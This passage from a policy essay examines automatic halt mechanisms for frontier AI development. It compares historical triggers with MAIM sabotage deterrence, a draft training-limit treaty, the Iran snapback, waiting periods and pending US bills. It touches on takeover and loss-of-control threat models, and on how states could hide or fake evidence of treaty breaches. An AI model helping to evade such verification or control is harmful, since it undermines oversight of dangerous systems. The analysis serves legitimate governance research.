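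The trigger fired in 1986, its only significant use before 2013 according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Later that year the Supreme Court struck down the part of the mechanism that let the head of GAO determine the cuts, ruling that an official whom Congress could remove could not exercise this executive power. In 1987 Congress gave that power to the president's budget office and postponed the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

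The limits did not control the deficit. The 1990 deficit was about $221 billion, more than twice the revised target of $100 billion. The trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the financial year, so optimistic assumptions could keep it from firing, and nothing happened if the deficit grew later.

In 1990 Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending and a rule that new tax and benefit laws must not increase the deficit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), these controls were meant to preserve savings Congress had already agreed, whereas the 1985 law was meant to make Congress find new ones. The new triggers were also fairer because they depended on what Congress did, whereas a recession could push the deficit past the old targets. Congress still avoided the largest later cuts.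 The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001) lists $6.8 billion that sequestration would otherwise have cut from the 2000 budget and $10.5 billion from the 2001 budget.

Congress tried the same threat again in 2011. It gave a joint committee until January 2012 to secure a law reducing deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years, and scheduled automatic cuts in case it failed. The committee did fail, but on 2 January 2013, just as the cuts were due, Congress postponed them to 1 March. They took effect that day and removed about $85 billion from that year's budget. In later years Congress repeatedly raised the spending limits that the cuts had lowered.

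Congress had also softened the cuts in advance by exempting Social Security pensions and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Yet it later extended the 2011 scheme's automatic cuts to benefit programmes beyond their planned end, to 2032, so a trigger can survive if legislators come to rely on the savings.

These triggers were weak commitments because the people they bound could change them. In Lohmann's theory of escape clauses, an override should carry a large enough penalty that governments use it only in a real crisis. Congress could override sequestration by passing an ordinary law, often as part of a larger budget deal that its members already wanted. Anthropic's board was in a similar position when it removed the company's pledge to pause, but it did not need another body's agreement.

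### False warnings of nuclear attack

When people decide how to respond to a nuclear warning, they can catch a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no sign of missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

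On 3 June 1980, the screens again showed Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. The sensors themselves showed no attack, so officers treated the warning as false. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a computer chip worth 46 cents.

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when the system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

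Petrov had no power to launch missiles, although popular accounts often present him as the man who stopped a nuclear war. His job was to advise his superiors, who might also have doubted the warning. His report still mattered because it gave them a reason to wait when they would have had only minutes to decide.

In all three years, people used information that the alarm was not based on. The Americans had other sensors to consult, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. A system that launched on the first warning would have had neither. Even Perimeter's officers had to wait for confirmation of nuclear explosions.

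These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement in general. No nuclear attack occurred, so every serious alarm was false and anyone who disbelieved it was right. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in a thousand years, an officer who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but will miss the only attack. Nobody knows how Petrov would have responded to a real launch of five missiles.

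The risks of ignoring a true alarm are also different for AI. Dismissing a true nuclear warning does little harm if enough forces would survive to retaliate, but ignoring a true alarm about an AI model may be catastrophic. Petrov's example therefore supports human control over irreversible responses much more than a developer's right to ignore a tripwire.

### Medical trials with a line that advises

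Researchers testing a new treatment have to decide when the results are clear enough to stop. If they wait too long, patients may keep receiving the worse treatment. But repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, as they do with AI models. If the treatment does nothing and the researchers check five times, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk is about 14 per cent.

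Statisticians keep repeated checks from raising the risk of a false alarm by setting a stricter line for early results. Under a widely used method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a result at the first of five checks crosses the line only if a difference that large would occur by chance in at most about one in 200,000 trials. The line relaxes at each later check and ends close to the usual 5 per cent, while the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent.

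An independent board of doctors and statisticians usually monitors a clinical trial's results, which the researchers running the trial don't see. The board treats the stopping threshold as guidance. It also considers side effects, evidence from other trials and whether the result makes medical sense before recommending whether to continue.

Sometimes the board's decision matches the numbers. In 1989, a large American trial was testing drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Among patients taking either of two of these drugs, 56 of 730 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped those two drugs on the board's recommendation. Doctors had been prescribing them widely because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives.

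A monitoring committee can also be right to continue a trial after the results cross a statistical threshold. In the Coronary Drug Project, which began in the 1960s, patients taking clofibrate seemed to be dying less often than those on placebo. The difference crossed the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold several times during the first 30 months. The committee knew that repeated checks can produce such results by chance and let the trial go on. After five years, 20.0 per cent of the clofibrate patients and 20.9 per cent of the placebo patients had died, so there was no clear benefit.

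The Women's Health Initiative was a set of American trials of hormone treatment with preset thresholds for stopping. In 2000 and 2001 its monitoring board saw signs of increased heart attacks, strokes and blood clots that had not crossed the threshold, and had the researchers inform the participants. In 2002 the breast cancer figures crossed the threshold and an overall index also showed more harm than benefit, so the board recommended ending the trial of combined hormones. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, stopped a related trial of oestrogen alone, although no threshold had been crossed and the board was divided.

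Discretion is easier to trust in a drug trial than at an AI company because the board members do not run the trial or profit from the drug. The published threshold still constrains them, since they have to explain their reasons if they go past it. Researchers also have to write the rule before they see any results, which stops them from choosing a convenient moment to declare success.

### What carries over to AI

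| Trigger | Did it fire in time? | Did people override it? | Effect on behaviour beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank capital rules | Usually too late to prevent losses | Seldom, though large banks were more likely to get help | Banks held extra capital |
| China's circuit breaker | Yes, but it may have worsened the fall | The regulator suspended it after four trading days | Some traders rushed to trade |
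| US circuit breaker, 2020 | Yes | No | Evidence conflicts |
| Automatic budget cuts | Sometimes, after delays | Congress repeatedly changed the law | The threat often failed to produce a deal |
| Nuclear warnings, 1979–1983 | There was no attack to detect | Officers judged the alarms false | Unclear |
| Clinical-trial boundaries | Often | Boards may continue past the line or stop before it | Researchers set rules in advance |

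The bank rules suggest that developers and regulators should judge an AI tripwire by how early it fires as well as how often it is wrong. A trigger that caught 92 per cent of bank failures still did little to reduce losses. For AI, this is a reason to measure during training rather than rely on a single test at the end, even if the early measurements are less accurate.

How a trigger affects behaviour beforehand seems to depend on what people can do to avoid it. A bank can move away from the threshold by raising capital, which also makes it safer. A trader cannot keep the whole market from falling and can only sell before the halt. An AI developer can act like the bank and build safeguards early, as Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would encourage, or act like the trader and rush to release a model before the next test. If good safeguards allow a developer to continue past a tripwire,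 it has a reason to build them early. If the tripwire depends only on the amount of compute, making the model safer does not help the developer avoid a halt.

Other fields can also tune their triggers in ways that AI developers cannot yet. The US circuit breaker has rarely fired, but exchanges can check a proposed threshold against decades of daily prices. The S&P 500, for example, fell 7 per cent or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. Bank supervisors have hundreds of failures to study, and statisticians can calculate how often a stopping line will give a false alarm. AI developers have few confirmed examples of dangerous models, and each new generation may be dangerous in a different way. The FDIC officials' worry about fitting triggers to the last crisis is therefore more serious for AI.

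Even exchanges with all that data set their thresholds too low in 1997 and too high in 1998. This is a reason to expect mistakes in the first AI tripwires and to let someone correct them. But the budget cuts show what can happen if the party a rule restrains can also change it. The exchanges changed their thresholds after an event, with the regulator's approval, and the new thresholds applied to future market falls.

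The length of a mistaken halt also matters. A false alarm on the American stock market now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless the market has fallen by a fifth. Stopping a large training run for weeks costs far more, so the exchanges' tolerance for error does not directly apply to AI development. A brief automatic pause to check an alarm would be more comparable to a trading halt.

Finally, people remember triggers that failed dramatically more than those that worked quietly. China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days and inspired several academic papers, while few people outside finance have heard of a bank that quietly raised capital to avoid intervention. The same bias affects stories about discretion. Petrov is famous because he doubted an alarm and was right, but the supervisors who watched failing banks for 631 days and did too little are mostly anonymous.

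## Could rival states bind each other to automatic halts?

No authority could force the United States or China to halt AI development the way a regulator can close a bank that runs short of capital. If the two countries agreed to halt, each would have to enforce the agreement against the other and would worry that the other was continuing in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. It suggests making cheating more than 100 times slower, so that a forbidden training run that would normally take a month would take over eight years.

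Waiting may also be more dangerous than it was in the nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a state that could gain V by destroying its enemy's nuclear arsenal. The attack costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, an attack with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102. If the chance of success is one in ten, the prize must exceed 910. A country that can reliably retaliate can therefore wait. In the paper's model of a race to build AI that matches people at everything, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too.

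Such complete dominance may not be possible. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that even artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. But a government that feared such dominance might act before anyone knew whether the fear was justified.

### Threats of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed turning this fear into a deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to building superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project. Each state would expect this of the others and so have less reason to try to build superintelligence.

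The attacker could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the rival a chance to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their main example of a line that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

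No part of MAIM is automatic. Spies have to find the project, and leaders have to judge that it has crossed the line and then order an attack that might start a war. But MAIM does move the decision from the developer, who is tempted to continue, to a rival that wants the work to stop. The rival also has a better reason to follow through than the president in Kahn's account of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage might still prevent the harm.

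### Would the threat work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is.

An intelligence recursion is a poor red line by these standards. It comes shortly before the final danger, so rivals might have too little time to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, which lets a state advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult too, since a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government would know less.

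Inspections would help, and the proposal's supporters hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat only works if outsiders can monitor whether a state has crossed a line, and they can't do that until the threat has persuaded states to let them in.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from one made before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. A state might have to threaten much broader attacks, with a greater risk of war, to deter a rival that expected to win lasting dominance.

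Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, and no rival has tested it. States could explain their limits in talks, and early, minor sabotage would also serve as a warning. Even if a rival raced on, it would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres.

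One weakness of the comparison with cyberattacks is that everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI without any visible event. Even with close access to Anthropic, METR struggled to measure AI's effect on the company's research, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that calls for a response is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM shouldn't have to meet the conditions for nuclear retaliation, because it aims to disrupt a project before the project succeeds.

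Delaney roughly estimates the chance that a Chinese threat of sabotage would work if the United States were ahead in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the threat about a 25 per cent chance of working. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a threat that seems fairly plausible at each stage can still be unlikely to work overall.

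### An agreed limit on training

MIRI recommends basing deterrence on earlier signs that are easier to see, such as the concentration of chips in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty that uses such signs. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join.

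| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

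Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster would therefore be little use for forbidden training. States would have 120 days to register their larger clusters. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers train stronger models within the limits. To check for secret work, the two governments would use inspections, satellites, spying, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

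The main limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recognised this compromise. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

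The draft treats declared training and suspected cheating in opposite ways. Either country's inspectors can stop a declared run by withholding their signature, so disagreement leads to a halt. When one country suspects another of cheating, the procedure is different:

1. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If this doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.
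3. The council can order an inspection of the suspected site, which the accused country must open within 24 hours.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The council needs consensus to act, so if the United States or China accused the other, the accused state could block both the inspection and the finding.

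The draft's remedy for such a deadlock resembles MAIM. A country with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The treaty would give states clearer limits and better evidence than MAIM, but still leave the final response to a rival's discretion.

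Deadlock could weaken the limits too. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the training thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore let stricter limits expire by refusing to approve them.

### How the Iran snapback worked

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, deadlock in the United Nations Security Council would restore sanctions rather than block them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted sanctions. The United States and its European allies worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore arranged for the old sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a mechanism known as the snapback.

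1. A party to the deal that suspected a violation first took its complaint to a joint commission. Talks there and between foreign ministers could last about five weeks.
2. If the party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". This started a 30-day clock.
3. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
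4. If the Council didn't adopt the resolution within the 30 days, the sanctions returned.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). A veto normally protects the accused, but Russia could not use one to protect Iran here, because the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain or France could make a complaint and then veto that resolution.

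*Demonstrating Restraint* describes the snapback as a self-executing punishment that depends on a signal of rule-breaking. The signal was a complaint that nobody had to prove to the Council, so the accuser had a great deal of discretion. One restraint on false complaints was Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own promises.

### What happened when states used it

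The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly arguing that a country that had left the deal could no longer use the snapback. Washington announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government disregarded the announcement.

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. Iran had broken its limit on enriched uranium in 2019, and the three countries had begun the formal dispute process in January 2020, but they then waited more than five years. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Triggering the automatic penalty earlier might have made that use of force unnecessary.

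On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, with nine against and two abstaining. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. The 19 September resolution had too few votes to pass even if no country had a veto, so it did not test the most unusual part of the design, which lets a single veto restore the sanctions.

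Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid, arguing that the three European countries had broken their own promises under the deal and had not properly followed the dispute process. The Europeans answered that they had started that process in 2020 and that Iran had clearly violated the deal. In October Iran, Russia and China declared that the whole resolution had expired on schedule. The European Union restored its own sanctions, but Russia and China did not accept that the UN sanctions were back in force.

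The default rule kept Iran's supporters from blocking the return of sanctions, but each government still chose whether to enforce them. A penalty built into chips would need fewer governments to cooperate.

### What would an AI snapback look like?

If the United States and China adopted the MIRI treaty but reversed its rule for deadlock, a complaint would lead to a penalty after a set period unless both countries agreed to cancel it. Neither country could then avoid a penalty by refusing to agree.

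| Arrangement | What starts the response | What happens if the two countries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A rival judges that a project is too dangerous | The rival decides whether to attack |
| MIRI draft treaty | A complaint to the council | The council does nothing, but the accuser may still act alone |
| AI snapback | A complaint | The penalty takes effect |

The penalty would have to be ready in advance, as the old sanctions on Iran were. Scher and colleagues mention two possible ways to discourage countries from leaving the treaty. One is switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and the other is chips that need several countries' approval to keep running. A snapback could use either, though after a mistake, lapsed approvals would be easier to restore than clusters that had been permanently shut off.

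Some penalties would reward the violator. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which hardware only verifies compliance, and states respond to a breach mainly by no longer complying themselves. A country that wanted to race might welcome that response, because its breach would free it from the limits. An AI snapback would need to restrict the violator's chips while keeping the limits on everyone else.

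Thirty days would also be far too long, because the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier compute example would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The suspected work would have to stop as soon as the complaint arrived and resume if the accusation turned out to be false.

An immediate stop would let a country interrupt its rival's work with a false accusation. One remedy would be to make the accuser stop comparable work while inspectors investigate, so that it loses as much time as the accused. But an accuser with a secret project could make a false complaint, halt both countries' declared work and continue the secret project. Equal pauses would therefore discourage false complaints only if inspectors could also find undeclared clusters.

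Better inspection has to avoid false accusations as well as catch cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates each method on how likely it is to quickly catch a highly motivated major government cheating and how often it would give a false alarm. Under MAIM or the draft treaty, leaders could look at a doubtful result and decide not to respond. Under a snapback, their own side's complaint alone would trigger the penalty, so they would have to make that judgement before complaining.

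### Penalties that need no complaint

Patell and Guest consider removing the accuser as well. Under automatic degradation, credible evidence of a breach would lock or gradually destroy the violator's own assets, such as its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if it detects that their owner has launched a first strike, an attack meant to prevent retaliation. They add that the trigger could be the breach of another promise, which could include a promise to halt AI training.

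This ties a state's hands by having a machine impose the penalty, so enforcement doesn't depend on voters or on other governments keeping up sanctions. The state could also choose how long the lock lasts and how fast the damage grows. But the penalty would still have to outweigh the gain from cheating, and a false trigger would impose the same loss on a state that had done nothing wrong.

Even a rare fault could become likely over the life of a treaty. If a device had a 2 per cent chance of triggering falsely each year, the chance of at least one false trigger in 20 years would be about 33 per cent. If the United States and China each had such a device and the faults were independent, the chance would rise to about 55 per cent.

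This danger would be smaller if someone could cancel the penalty, as the Security Council could have done for Iran by voting to keep the sanctions lifted. Patell and Guest warn that a state that had gained overwhelming power from AI might use the cancelling mechanism to escape punishment, for instance by pressuring whoever controlled it, but that without such a mechanism nobody could stop a disastrous false positive. They leave open whether it would be better to have one.

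A state could also build new AI systems outside the scheme. Patell and Guest suggest that the device might treat this as a breach and degrade the existing systems, but it would first have to detect the new ones. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they doubt whether it should.

### Faking a breach and hiding one

The more a penalty would hurt, the more a rival could gain by triggering it falsely. Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation with an active shield, a weapon that unlocks only when it detects an attack on its owner. An enemy defeats the shield by hiding the attack, but has to fake a breach to misuse automatic degradation. A state that really is breaking its promise wants to hide the evidence.

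Patell and Guest suggest that a digital message may often be easier to hide than to fake, because blocking it can be enough to hide it, while faking one may require a forged signature. For physical evidence such as radar echoes, ground vibrations or other emissions, creating a false signal may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real one.

A training limit could run into both problems. Suppose every declared data centre had to send a signed report of the operations its chips had performed. A rival would find it hard to forge a report of an illegal run, but the owner could stop sending reports. Treating silence as a breach would address this, but it would also let a rival trigger the penalty by cutting a cable.

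The treaty could allow some time for repairs before missing reports counted as a breach. But a large cluster could pass the training limit within hours, so a delay of a day would be long enough to cheat. A safer rule would pause training as soon as the reports stopped and impose the lasting penalty only if inspectors at the site found that the owner had cheated. An innocent owner whose cable was cut would then lose only a few hours or days of work. However, someone would again have to decide whether a breach had taken place.

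## What lies between a self-executing rule and a free choice?

A treaty would be only partly automatic if it paused training whenever a data centre stopped reporting but let inspectors decide the penalty. Rules for companies can also combine automatic steps with human judgment. A developer can wait a fixed time after training each model, obey a regulator's orders, let outsiders watch and publish what they find, or stop by default unless somebody signs an override.

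### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars one use of a model for a set number of days. It starts when training ends, so nobody has to detect a danger first. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try one as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

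The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei describes this as a broad spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. People disagree about where on this spectrum the danger begins, but the wait can be timed without settling that question.

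Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. The proposal resembles the best arrangement in Amador and colleagues' model of temptation, which sets a minimum and leaves people free only to exceed it. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the law, though the company may lengthen it over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

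Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. If only six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six such waits would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do.

Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working during a wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

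In a simplified example, a new model makes research 50 per cent faster than the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, the older model does the work the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses 20 days of progress. Over six generations it waits 360 days and loses 120 days of progress. If each new model instead made research ten times faster, the company would lose 54 days in each wait. A waiting period therefore slows research most after a large jump in ability, without anyone having to measure the jump.

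Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone two earlier milestones: the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For these estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the idea but would make the wait longer.

Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, gaining a year of delay would require a wait of about six months.

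Fourteen days is also too short for much testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days, or four weeks, are appropriate for most evaluations. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5. Under Anthropic's rule, a new model could begin work on its successor before a similar evaluation had finished.

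A waiting period also needs more judgement than it seems to, because someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended and which research aims at capabilities. A developer could release a series of small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. It could also label a project as safety research even if its results would make the next model stronger.

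In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of models were dangerous, 98 out of every 100 waits would hold up a safe model. Each delay would do fairly little harm, because the company knows the wait is coming and can plan other work. The more serious weakness is that the wait ends on schedule even if the model is dangerous.

### What the law can already stop

A regulator can keep a dangerous model on hold for longer and loses no sales by doing so. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

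None of this is automatic, because officials have to examine a model and decide what to do about it. The power to restrict a model also applies only to the European market, so a company that could no longer sell its model there might still train it, or use it for its own research, in the United States.

US state laws do less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. LawAI likewise describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring disclosure and reporting. Neither law halts any work when a test fails or an incident is reported.

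California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that ignored its own halt clause could face a fine. But the developer can change the clause first if it publishes and explains the change.

The federal government already controls some releases less formally. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements as a de facto licensing system. By October the administration had not published the framework behind it, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Such a system might well stop a dangerous model. But a rival or a foreign government cannot predict what officials will do under rules it has never seen, so the system adds little to the credibility of any particular halt.

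Courts could also become involved. Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such an order would state its own condition for restarting work.

### Who could block a model under the US bills?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

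The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on private verification organisations that the government would license. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the government within 72 hours, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This referral was the nearest thing to a tripwire in the bill, but the Commerce secretary would still have decided whether to issue an emergency order. In 72 hours, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples could complete about a tenth of a 10²⁶-operation run.

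The July bill, as published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), also defined acceptable risk by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. This is ethically reasonable, but it makes a halt harder to predict, because a company could respond to a bad test result by citing diseases its model might help cure.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and it relies on independent verifiers. Like the expiring chip licence, it would cause a halt if officials did nothing, but the halt would apply to release and not to training.

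The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also stop models that pose what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

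Beyond blocking single models, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to keep people overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

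A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. It would let the Homeland Security Department, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

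| Bill | Who would test | Who could block | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | The developer has not obtained approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency |
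| AI Kill Switch Act | Not its main concern | Homeland Security Department | The system could cause catastrophic harm |

Each of these findings calls for judgement. Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block releases and training, but wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland replies that contested judgements are very hard to avoid while the science of measuring risk is so weak. He still prefers government decisions to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

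Outside deciders face their own pressures, and political leaders can change their minds quickly, so a halt that depends on one official can be hard to predict. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and later signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of AI companies.

It therefore matters whether a law gives the power to one authority or several. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a draft by Anthropic would have applied only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake and would have made the Commerce Department in effect the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model from being released. FRONTIER's July text also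 made its emergency order the only way to suspend a developer over imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly said otherwise. Having a single authority protects developers from conflicting orders, but no one else can act if that authority declines to.

Whether a company obeys an order also depends partly on the penalties. The July FRONTIER text set a fine of $10 million a day for defying an order, or $600 million over 60 days. A company that expected to earn more than that could pay the fine and carry on. The Kill Switch Act would double the daily fine. The FRONTIER text also allowed prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations, a penalty that a chief executive can't pass on to shareholders.

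### Observers who can publish

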